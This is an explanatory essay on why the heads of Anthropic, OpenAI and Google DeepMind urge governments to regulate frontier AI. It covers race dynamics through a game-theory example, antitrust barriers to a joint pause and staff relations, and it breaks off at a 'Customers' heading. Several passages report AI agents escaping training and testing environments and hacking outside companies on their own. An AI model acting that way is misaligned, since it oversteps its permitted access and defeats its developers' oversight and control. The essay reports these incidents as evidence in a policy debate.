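# Why the Heads of Frontier AI Companies Engage Governments on Catastrophic Risk

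## Frontier AI companies and their appeals to government, 2022 to 2026

On 30 November 2026, four years to the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, senior figures at three leading AI developers asked for limits on their own technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a law for the most advanced AI, with outside testing and a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. In the memo *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the British prime minister Andy Burnham's call that day for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026),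 Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier and asked both how worried they were about the pace of progress.

All three are frontier AI companies (or frontier labs), meaning they train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Since 2023 their heads have given similar warnings to the White House, the US Senate, the British government and the UN Security Council.

These appeals are unusual. VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *AI leaders beg* that most businesses have fought limits on competition for as long as capitalism has existed. The AI companies are also growing very quickly. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, and the company first sold shares to the public eleven days before Amodei suggested that the government should have the power to block training runs and releases.

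The companies do not want to stop, either. Altman and Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and Amodei considers a general pause both infeasible and undesirable. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, argued with some sarcasm that anyone who runs an AI company and thinks AI is moving too fast could slow down. To a limited extent, the companies have. Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. But Amodei promised only that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, while he proposed a law that would make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. The companies explain such gaps by saying that they are in a race and that any company that slows down alone will fall behind.

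Governments have often been less keen on AI regulation than the companies asking for it. In September, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that President Trump had dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy" and that the Speaker of the House had largely deferred to the White House.

### The companies and their heads

Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, with AI safety as its stated focus. It makes the Claude models. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times in *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). It had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter and has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power. Its initial public offering in November raised $81.3 billion, a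 record according to CBS News in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the company was valued at about $1.5 trillion when trading began.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally weigh its stated mission alongside returns to shareholders. The co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the shareholder votes through a single special share, so outside investors would struggle to overrule Amodei if he slowed the company down. The spending commitments make slowing down harder, since Anthropic must find $70 billion of the committed money before September 2027 and slower releases would bring in less of it.

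OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human or superhuman ability, and trusted a nonprofit to build it more than they trusted Google, a for-profit company that then had the leading lab (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). The business is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. After a restructuring in October 2025, the original nonprofit kept control and Microsoft held about 27 percent. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. As a private company, OpenAI files no public quarterly accounts, so outsiders know its revenue only from executives' announcements and press reports.

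Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now manages the laboratory and reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. Hassabis's public appeals are still influential, but others now oversee the development of Google's Gemini models. Alphabet reported revenue of more than $400 billion for 2025, most of it from advertising, so it depends far less on selling AI models than Anthropic and OpenAI do.

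Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. It is now called SpaceXAI and is part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Microsoft and Meta also build large models. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, said in the week of the November essays that there was "no path forward without regulation".

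### What the companies warn about

In this debate, catastrophic risk means the chance that AI contributes to mass death, the collapse of vital systems or a lasting loss of human control. The companies and their critics usually divide it into four kinds.

Making and spreading a dangerous pathogen takes training that few people have. A model that can answer expert questions, correct mistakes and suggest the next step could supply part of that training to someone who wants to cause harm and would otherwise fail. The developer's defences include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and blocking them before they reach it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can remove much of that protection.

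Cyber misuse poses a similar risk to biological misuse, and there is more evidence for it. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so nobody's messages are exposed yet, but it alarmed cryptographers, who formed an emergency review group. On the same day, Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. He thought its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work.

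Loss of control happens when an AI system pursues something its operators did not intend and they fail to notice or cannot stop it, even if nobody means any harm. OpenAI's September pause followed a small case of this, in which an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman called the pause "a real competitive cost". Earlier that month, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI because one of its systems had hacked into another AI company on its own. Neither incident came close to a catastrophe, but they show that an AI system can break out of its limits without anyone telling it to, which sceptics in 2023 could still treat as speculation.

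The last kind of danger is the automation of AI research. If AI systems can design and train more capable successors with little human help, each generation may arrive faster than the one before, which is called recursive self-improvement. This would make the other dangers worse, because people would have less time to test each model before the next one exists. In a letter that Burnham read to the committee, the British government's AI Security Institute said it had found evidence that AI is already speeding up the development of new models, but that how far this will go is highly uncertain. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces part of the letter.

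Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster is not fixed but depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. If he is right, laws could reduce the risk. The same premise supports his decision to build AI, since a careful developer could lower the total risk by taking part. People who doubt that any developer can be careful enough reject this case for building it, and some of them support a ban.

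### Self-regulation, lobbying and regulatory capture

Self-regulation means that companies set and enforce their own rules, alone or as an industry. American film studios, for example, give their films age ratings through a trade association, though no law requires it. AI companies have relied heavily on a related tool, the voluntary commitment, which is a public, legally non-binding promise to a government.

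Lobbying is paid work to influence legislators and officials. For example, a restaurant association lobbies when it hires a former congressional aide to argue against a higher minimum wage. US law requires the association to disclose part of that work each quarter.

Regulatory capture is harder to recognise. It means steering regulation away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry, or part of it. Suppose taxi owners dominate the city board that issues taxi licences, and the board keeps the number low. Passengers wait longer and pay more, while the owners defend the cap as a safety measure. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, makes this charge against Amodei's plan. He argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large company can absorb and a small one cannot.

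A rule that suits large companies may also benefit the public. A requirement to test for biological misuse could burden small developers most and still be worth having if their models can do serious damage, and AI safety advocates have long argued that they can. To support the charge, a critic has to show that the public would be better off with a different rule or none.

### A chronology of the appeals

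- On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris received the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft at the White House.
- On 22 May 2023 Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever called for public oversight of future superintelligent systems and warned against applying similar standards to much weaker technology, an appeal that The Decoder covered in *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.
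- On 24 May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in London.
- On 30 May 2023 all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- On 21 July 2023 seven companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, made the first voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House.
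- In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI oversight, which President Trump rescinded soon after he returned to office in January 2025.
- Governments and companies met at international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026.
- In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, and Congress did little about it.
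- On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the largest models.
- On 29 September 2025 he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed that state's RAISE Act in December.
- In June and July 2026 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan for regulating frontier AI, all within five weeks, as Constantin noted in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026).
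- On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis backed him within nine hours.
- Also in September, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.
- On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.
- On 30 November 2026 Amodei published his second essay, and Altman and Brockman their memo.

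Four years of appeals have produced promises, summits and a few state laws, but Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models. The proposed scope of regulation has barely changed since Altman's appeal of May 2023. The 2026 plans also target the few most powerful models and leave the rest of the industry largely alone. We would expect this narrow scope from people who think the danger lies in those models. It is also convenient for companies that sell a lot of ordinary software, although the models it covers are their own.

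### Possible motives

The simplest explanation is that the heads of these companies fear what they are building but cannot slow down alone without losing ground, so they want a rule that binds everyone. A reputation for responsibility may also matter, because it helps with recruits, customers, voters and investors. Sacks's charge amounts to what economists call raising rivals' costs, which means gaining an advantage by backing a rule that burdens competitors more than oneself. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Acting voluntarily so that legislators see less need for a stricter binding rule is known as heading off law. The companies also have technical knowledge that officials need, and a company that supplies it gains access to the people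 who write the rules. Finally, the companies have money to protect, which gives them reason to spend on lobbying and elections while they ask for oversight.

These motives can operate together, in one company and in one person. Anthropic's delay of its next model is consistent with several of them. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. The delay sets Anthropic back against OpenAI and Google, as one would expect if the fear is real. It also reassures worried staff and gives Amodei an example to show legislators. An observer can learn more from cases in which the motives would lead to different actions, such as when a bill would cost a company money and give it no advantage over its competitors.

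## Fear of the technology and the pressure to race

The heads of the frontier labs say that they fear the technology but cannot slow down alone without losing ground to competitors. VandeHei and Allen write more bluntly that the companies trust neither themselves nor each other to control what they are building in an unregulated race. If this is why the companies engage governments, their fear should predate their profits, and they should have given something up because of it.

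### Warnings before the products

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who was then running the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. In a second post a few days later he asked governments to regulate it. But that May he told Elon Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that someone other than Google had better do it first. They and several others announced OpenAI in December. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

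Amodei dates his work on the risks to 2016, when he was a researcher at Google. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he wrote that year with five colleagues, is about accidents with fairly ordinary machine-learning systems. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up. The paper is good evidence that Amodei already thought AI would be hard to control, but weaker evidence that he feared a catastrophe, since little of it concerns extinction. He now recalls that the lack of easy answers made him wonder whether to work in the field at all.

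Demis Hassabis and his co-founders asked for an ethics board as part of the deal when Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In January 2015 Hassabis signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, had said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century.

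The three men held this fear before 2023, so they did not invent it that year to shape a law. That doesn't tell us what drives them now, since a person can sincerely hold a belief for ten years and also find it useful. The fear was useful early on, too, as OpenAI and Anthropic both recruited people who were worried about AI. Altman also gave up nothing in 2015 by asking for rules on an industry he had not yet joined.

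It is also puzzling that such frightened people asked for so little for so long. Amodei (2026) explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that most officials looked at what AI could do at the time and saw something like a consumer app or cryptocurrency. Safety advocates, including Anthropic, therefore settled for measures such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, which he says were never enough. This is plausible, but those measures also placed little burden on Anthropic, so a company that wasn't frightened would have been about as likely to request them.

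### A race between two companies

A small worked example shows how the pressure to race operates. The numbers are invented.

Suppose only two companies build frontier AI, and each must choose to go slow or fast. If they choose the same speed, they share the market and each gets a commercial value of 6. If only one goes fast, it gets 10 and the other gets 1. The risk of a disaster is 1 percent if both go slow, 6 percent if one goes fast and 11 percent if both do. Each company loses 60 in a disaster, whichever of them caused it.

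A company's payoff is its commercial value minus the expected loss from disaster. For example, if both companies go slow, each gets 6 − (0.01 × 60) = 5.4. The last column uses a loss of 200 instead of 60.

| Company A | Company B | Risk of disaster | Payoffs to A and B, loss of 60 | Payoffs to A and B, loss of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| slow | slow | 1% | 5.4 and 5.4 | 4 and 4 |
| fast | slow | 6% | 6.4 and −2.6 | −2 and −11 |
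| slow | fast | 6% | −2.6 and 6.4 | −11 and −2 |
| fast | fast | 11% | −0.6 and −0.6 | −16 and −16 |

In the first case, the loss is 60. If B goes slow, A gets 5.4 by going slow and 6.4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets −2.6 by going slow and −0.6 by going fast. Going fast is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and get −0.6 each, though each would get 5.4 if both went slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises here even though each company has subtracted its own expected loss from the disaster in full.

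Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and her co-authors described the race on AI safety as a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Felstead (2026) uses their argument in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* to explain why no lab paused after the March 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause. No lab could be confident that the others would follow.

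Suppose a government fines any company that goes fast. A gains 1 by going fast if B is slow and 2 if B is fast, so a fine above 2 makes going slow the better choice in both cases. Both companies then go slow, neither pays the fine, and each is 6 better off than without the law. A company in this position could sincerely ask the government to forbid what it is doing. A fine of 1.5 would be less reliable. It would keep A slow as long as B was slow, but if A expected B to race, A would race too and pay the fine.

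Real companies choose their speed repeatedly, which makes an understanding to go slow slightly easier to sustain. If A cheats, it gains 1 in that round, but B can then race in every later round, and A loses 6 each time. This threat works only if B notices the cheating soon and the later rounds still matter. But training runs are easy to hide, and some people in the industry think the first company to automate AI research could gain a permanent lead.

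### Whether people who believed the warnings would stop

Critics often say that anyone who believed these warnings would simply stop. With a loss of 200, they are right. If B goes slow, A gets 4 by going slow and −2 by racing. If B races, A gets −11 by going slow and −16 by racing. Each company does better by going slow whatever the other does, so each would slow down without a law or an agreement.

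When A goes fast, it adds five percentage points to the risk, so its expected loss rises by 5 percent of the full loss, while it gains 4 or 5 in commercial value. If the full loss is below 80, going fast always pays. If it is above 100, going fast never does. In between, each company does best by matching the other. This middle case fits an offer that the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, made in June 2026. Felstead reports that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. With a loss of 90, verification would be enough, because neither company gains by cheating on a partner that has slowed down. With a loss of 60, a deal would also need a penalty for cheating. However, making the offer required little of Anthropic, since nobody has yet built the verification system.

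A loss of 200 is only about 33 times a company's ordinary share of the market. People who warn of human extinction should put the loss far higher, so the critics' objection seems stronger the more seriously one takes the warnings.

The companies reply that others would build the technology anyway. Suppose, in the example, that other developers would do the same dangerous work a few months later, so that the risk falls by half a percentage point instead of five when A slows down. The loss is still 200, so going fast adds only 1 to A's expected loss and still gains it 4 or 5, and A goes fast. A would slow down alone only if the loss were above 800, or above 1,000 if B were racing.

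A company that thinks it is more careful than its competitors can also argue that stopping would increase the risk. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), supposed that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and only 60 percent if someone else does. Stopping would then raise the risk by 20 percentage points, and the worse the disaster, the stronger the case for continuing. Anthropic similarly argues that a pause by one company would change who is in front, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

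A person can sincerely fear AI and still race to build it, but only while believing that stopping alone would do little good or some harm. Some evidence supports that belief. By Amodei's account, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a competitor would soon fill the gap. But Felstead points out that each lab may think itself more careful than the rest and conclude that it should keep going, and they cannot all be right. People who expected others to build the technology anyway have also added two of the strongest competitors to the race: OpenAI, whose founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers.

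Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He has not said what evidence would persuade him, so it is hard to hold him to that promise.

China complicates this because no American law could fine a Chinese company for developing AI quickly in China. In a September essay, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. In his November essay, he put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By his reasoning, even a perfect American law could slow development by a year at most unless China agreed to slow down too. Berkowitz says that David Sacks and other influential people in Silicon Valley spent the day of the September essay arguing that any slowdown would help adversaries catch up.

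### The Race to the Top

Amodei thinks a company can take part in the race and still make it safer, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". In his account, a company at the frontier develops a careful practice and shows that it works commercially, and other companies copy it because they want the same recruits, customers and press coverage. He is clear that the term does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

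In the two-company example, this means rewarding a company for going slow. A reward above 2 works as well as a fine above 2, and it doesn't require a government. Something like this seems to have happened at least once. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Later that month, the White House Accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

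A company gives up less by admitting outside evaluators than by delaying a model, though. Recruits and customers can see whether it admits evaluators, but they will find it much harder to see whether it trained a model two months later than it could have, and many customers would prefer the better model. The Race to the Top may therefore spread safety practices without slowing anyone down. Amodei seems to agree, since he now wants a law to set the pace of development.

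He also admits that the theory works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly and made many mistakes, but that its record still supports the strategy. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement, because nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic.

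A more basic difficulty is that the theory makes commercial success part of the safety plan. Almost anything that keeps Anthropic ahead can count as safety work, including a fast release that a purely commercial company would also have made. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that when Amodei called for a slower pace, his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A joint slowdown benefits the leading company because it keeps the order the same. Amodei may still be sincere, but his call for a joint slowdown is weaker evidence of his fear than a delay that Anthropic takes alone.

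### What the delays cost

Sacks asked for exactly that on the night of the September essay, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, everyone would know they were after regulatory capture. But refusing wouldn't prove that, because with a loss of 60, a frightened company would refuse just as a cynical one would. Accepting would be better evidence of a company's motives, since a company that only wanted to burden its competitors would have little reason to hold itself back.

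Anthropic has since partly accepted, putting back its release schedule for frontier models and delaying the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the companies are. If Anthropic's lead is three months, six weeks is half of it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no specific incident prompted the decision, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic is prepared to wait longer if necessary.

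Some readers of StanislavKrym's post were suspicious, including Archimedes, who wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out because they can't see Anthropic's training schedule. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. That seems right to us, since many employees would know. Anthropic is also now a listed company, and shareholders can sue if its chief executive misleads them about something this important.

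But ordinary business prudence explains some of the delay. Anthropic wanted part of the time to protect its model weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. A thief who copied them would have a powerful AI system without its safeguards, and would have stolen the company's most valuable property. Anthropic also announced the delay after it had completed its share sale, so the news could not lower the price investors paid.

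If a frightened company would be twice as likely as a purely commercial one to delay as Anthropic did, a reader who began with even odds that fear was part of the reason should move to two to one. That is a real shift, but well short of proof. Dearnaley pointed to another sacrifice: Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. Several such acts together are stronger evidence than one, provided they weren't all made to support the same announcement.

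OpenAI's September pause is weaker evidence of long-held fear because it followed an agent's escape from its training environment, and a company unconcerned about catastrophic risk might also stop work to fix such a fault. Altman gave safety as the reason for not going public in 2026, but a company can also have financial reasons to wait. His other changes required less sacrifice from OpenAI. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company now writes safety cases before training runs that it expects to make its models much more capable. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for the work to go ahead. Altman explained that the industry's older safety policies focused on the release of finished models and missed what happens during development.

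These sacrifices are all small compared with what the companies are spending to go faster. They show that Anthropic and OpenAI will accept delays of weeks. Nobody has seen either company give up its place in the race, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause unilaterally. The companies make small sacrifices alone and ask for a rule to cover the rest. We would expect this if the leaders' account of themselves were true, but also if the small sacrifices were for show.

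### Why the companies cannot simply agree

American antitrust law protects competition, so it is risky for AI companies to slow down together, even though that is the obvious solution if none can slow down alone.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, usually including agreements to limit output, are illegal "per se", which means that a court condemns them without hearing the justification. For example, if the three bakeries in a town agreed to bake less bread, they could not defend the agreement by showing that people were eating too much of it.

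A joint pause has the same form, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. A sincere concern for safety might not protect them in court. Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points to *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in which an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who were not their customers. But a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

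The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies the others, who then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect the others to follow. A formal contract to pause carries the most legal risk. The companies could more easily defend signing separately with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses, though a failed test at one company would still hold back another's products. Felstead's central point is that the commitments, checks and penalties for cheating that make a pause work are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement. In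 the example, the two companies need a penalty above 2 and would break the law by imposing it on each other.

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate between the companies or at least allow them to cooperate, and suggested a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, then disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported that Lehane did not expect to need a waiver and cited airlines, which may share sensitive information for safety.

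Altman and Amodei disagree less than it seems. Altman's view holds for cooperation that doesn't limit anyone's output, such as writing safety cases, comparing test methods and warning each other about incidents. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. An agreement on how fast to build the next model is much harder to defend, so Amodei had good reason to ask for legal protection for it.

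Within the week, on 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California on behalf of a wider class, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) explained in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the slowdown. They have no leaked emails or inside witnesses and rely almost entirely on the executives' public statements. They call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

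The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't need to, because honest fear is unlikely to excuse an agreement to limit output. It is less clear that the companies made such an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough for a conspiracy claim without facts that suggest an actual agreement. The three executives who endorsed Amodei's essay may just have agreed with it. Lehane's disclosure helps the plaintiffs more, because it shows that three of the companies were talking in private, although he said the talks were about safety. Whatever happens in court, the suit gives company lawyers, who were already cautious, a reason to keep executives from discussing pace at all. Just Security reported that employees of leading developers often cite their own lawyers' antitrust worries as a main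 reason the companies don't cooperate more.

Some critics think the companies want the antitrust exemption for its own sake. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, since the two together could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller AI company Cohere, called the idea "a cartel by another name". Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Gomez has his own interests as a competitor of these companies, but the worry is reasonable, because executives who meet to discuss how fast to build their models could easily drift into discussing prices or release dates.

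Several antitrust specialists think the companies can do a lot without a general exemption. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by Miller, argues that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an exemption suggests. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists some ways to do this work under current law. One law guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages, though it excludes agreements that restrict output. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

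The Justice Department and the FTC could also issue new guidance. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, over the dissent of Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner. They have since asked the public what should replace them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank, asked in its reply for guidance on AI safety in particular.

Guidance would make it easier to share tests and warnings. It could also explain when a court might judge a pause by the rule of reason, but it could not make a binding agreement on pace safe from lawsuits. Congress could do so by passing a law that required every frontier developer to stop at certain levels of capability. The companies would then be obeying the law, which nobody could reasonably call a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

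## Reputation with staff, customers, voters and investors

A company that gives something up for safety may recover part of the loss through a better reputation. But employees, customers, voters and investors want different things from a frontier AI company, and a warning that attracts one group can put off another. Meetings with heads of government help with more of these groups, because they suggest that people with access to secret intelligence take the company seriously. When Rishi Sunak received Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in May 2023, Anthropic had been selling its first model for ten weeks, yet it appeared as an equal of OpenAI and Google.

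### Staff

Several rich companies compete for the few people who can train frontier models, so a company needs something to offer besides money. Many of these people worry about AI. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product and that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Several former employees told her that the founders had left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough.

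The recruits in Amodei's account of the Race to the Top are weak evidence that a reputation for safety attracts staff, because new employees have reason to flatter their boss when explaining why they joined. Departures from OpenAI are better evidence. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling future AI and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. The Next Web reported that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic the same month. Another OpenAI safety team broke up in October 2024 when its leader resigned, and the company disbanded a third in February 2026.

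A company that hires people for their convictions may find them harder to keep quiet. The researcher Jacob Coxon made headlines around the world when he quit Anthropic over safety in September 2026, and in November he spoke at a protest outside its headquarters. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. According to Fortune (2026), the company asks recruits what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question is sensible because the stock could make them millionaires, but well-prepared candidates will know which answer the company wants.

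On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller laboratories. By the next day there were more than 1,200 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

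Amodei and other senior executives signed the letter, so it was not a revolt. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a statement in which OpenAI agreed that the world may at some point need to pace AI and offered to help with work led by the US government. The signatories asked the government for tools and did not ask their employers to slow down, so signing carried little risk. Still, the executives learned from the letter what more than a thousand hard-to-replace people thought. Amodei called for a slower pace about six weeks later. The timing suggests that staff opinion mattered, but the incidents of that summer could explain his decision equally well.

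OpenAI's relations with its safety staff soon got worse. On 9 October the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say what information was involved.

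Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more detail about the problem. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also feared that how OpenAI had talked about the firings would discourage other employees from disagreeing openly.

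Both accounts could be partly true, since a person can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work. Outsiders cannot judge how true each one is without knowing what the three shared. The firings show that OpenAI will accept damage to its reputation among safety researchers when something else matters more to it, whether that was responding to a serious leak or controlling what evaluators hear. OpenAI fired the three less than a month after Altman had promised to let outside evaluators into the company.

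### Customers

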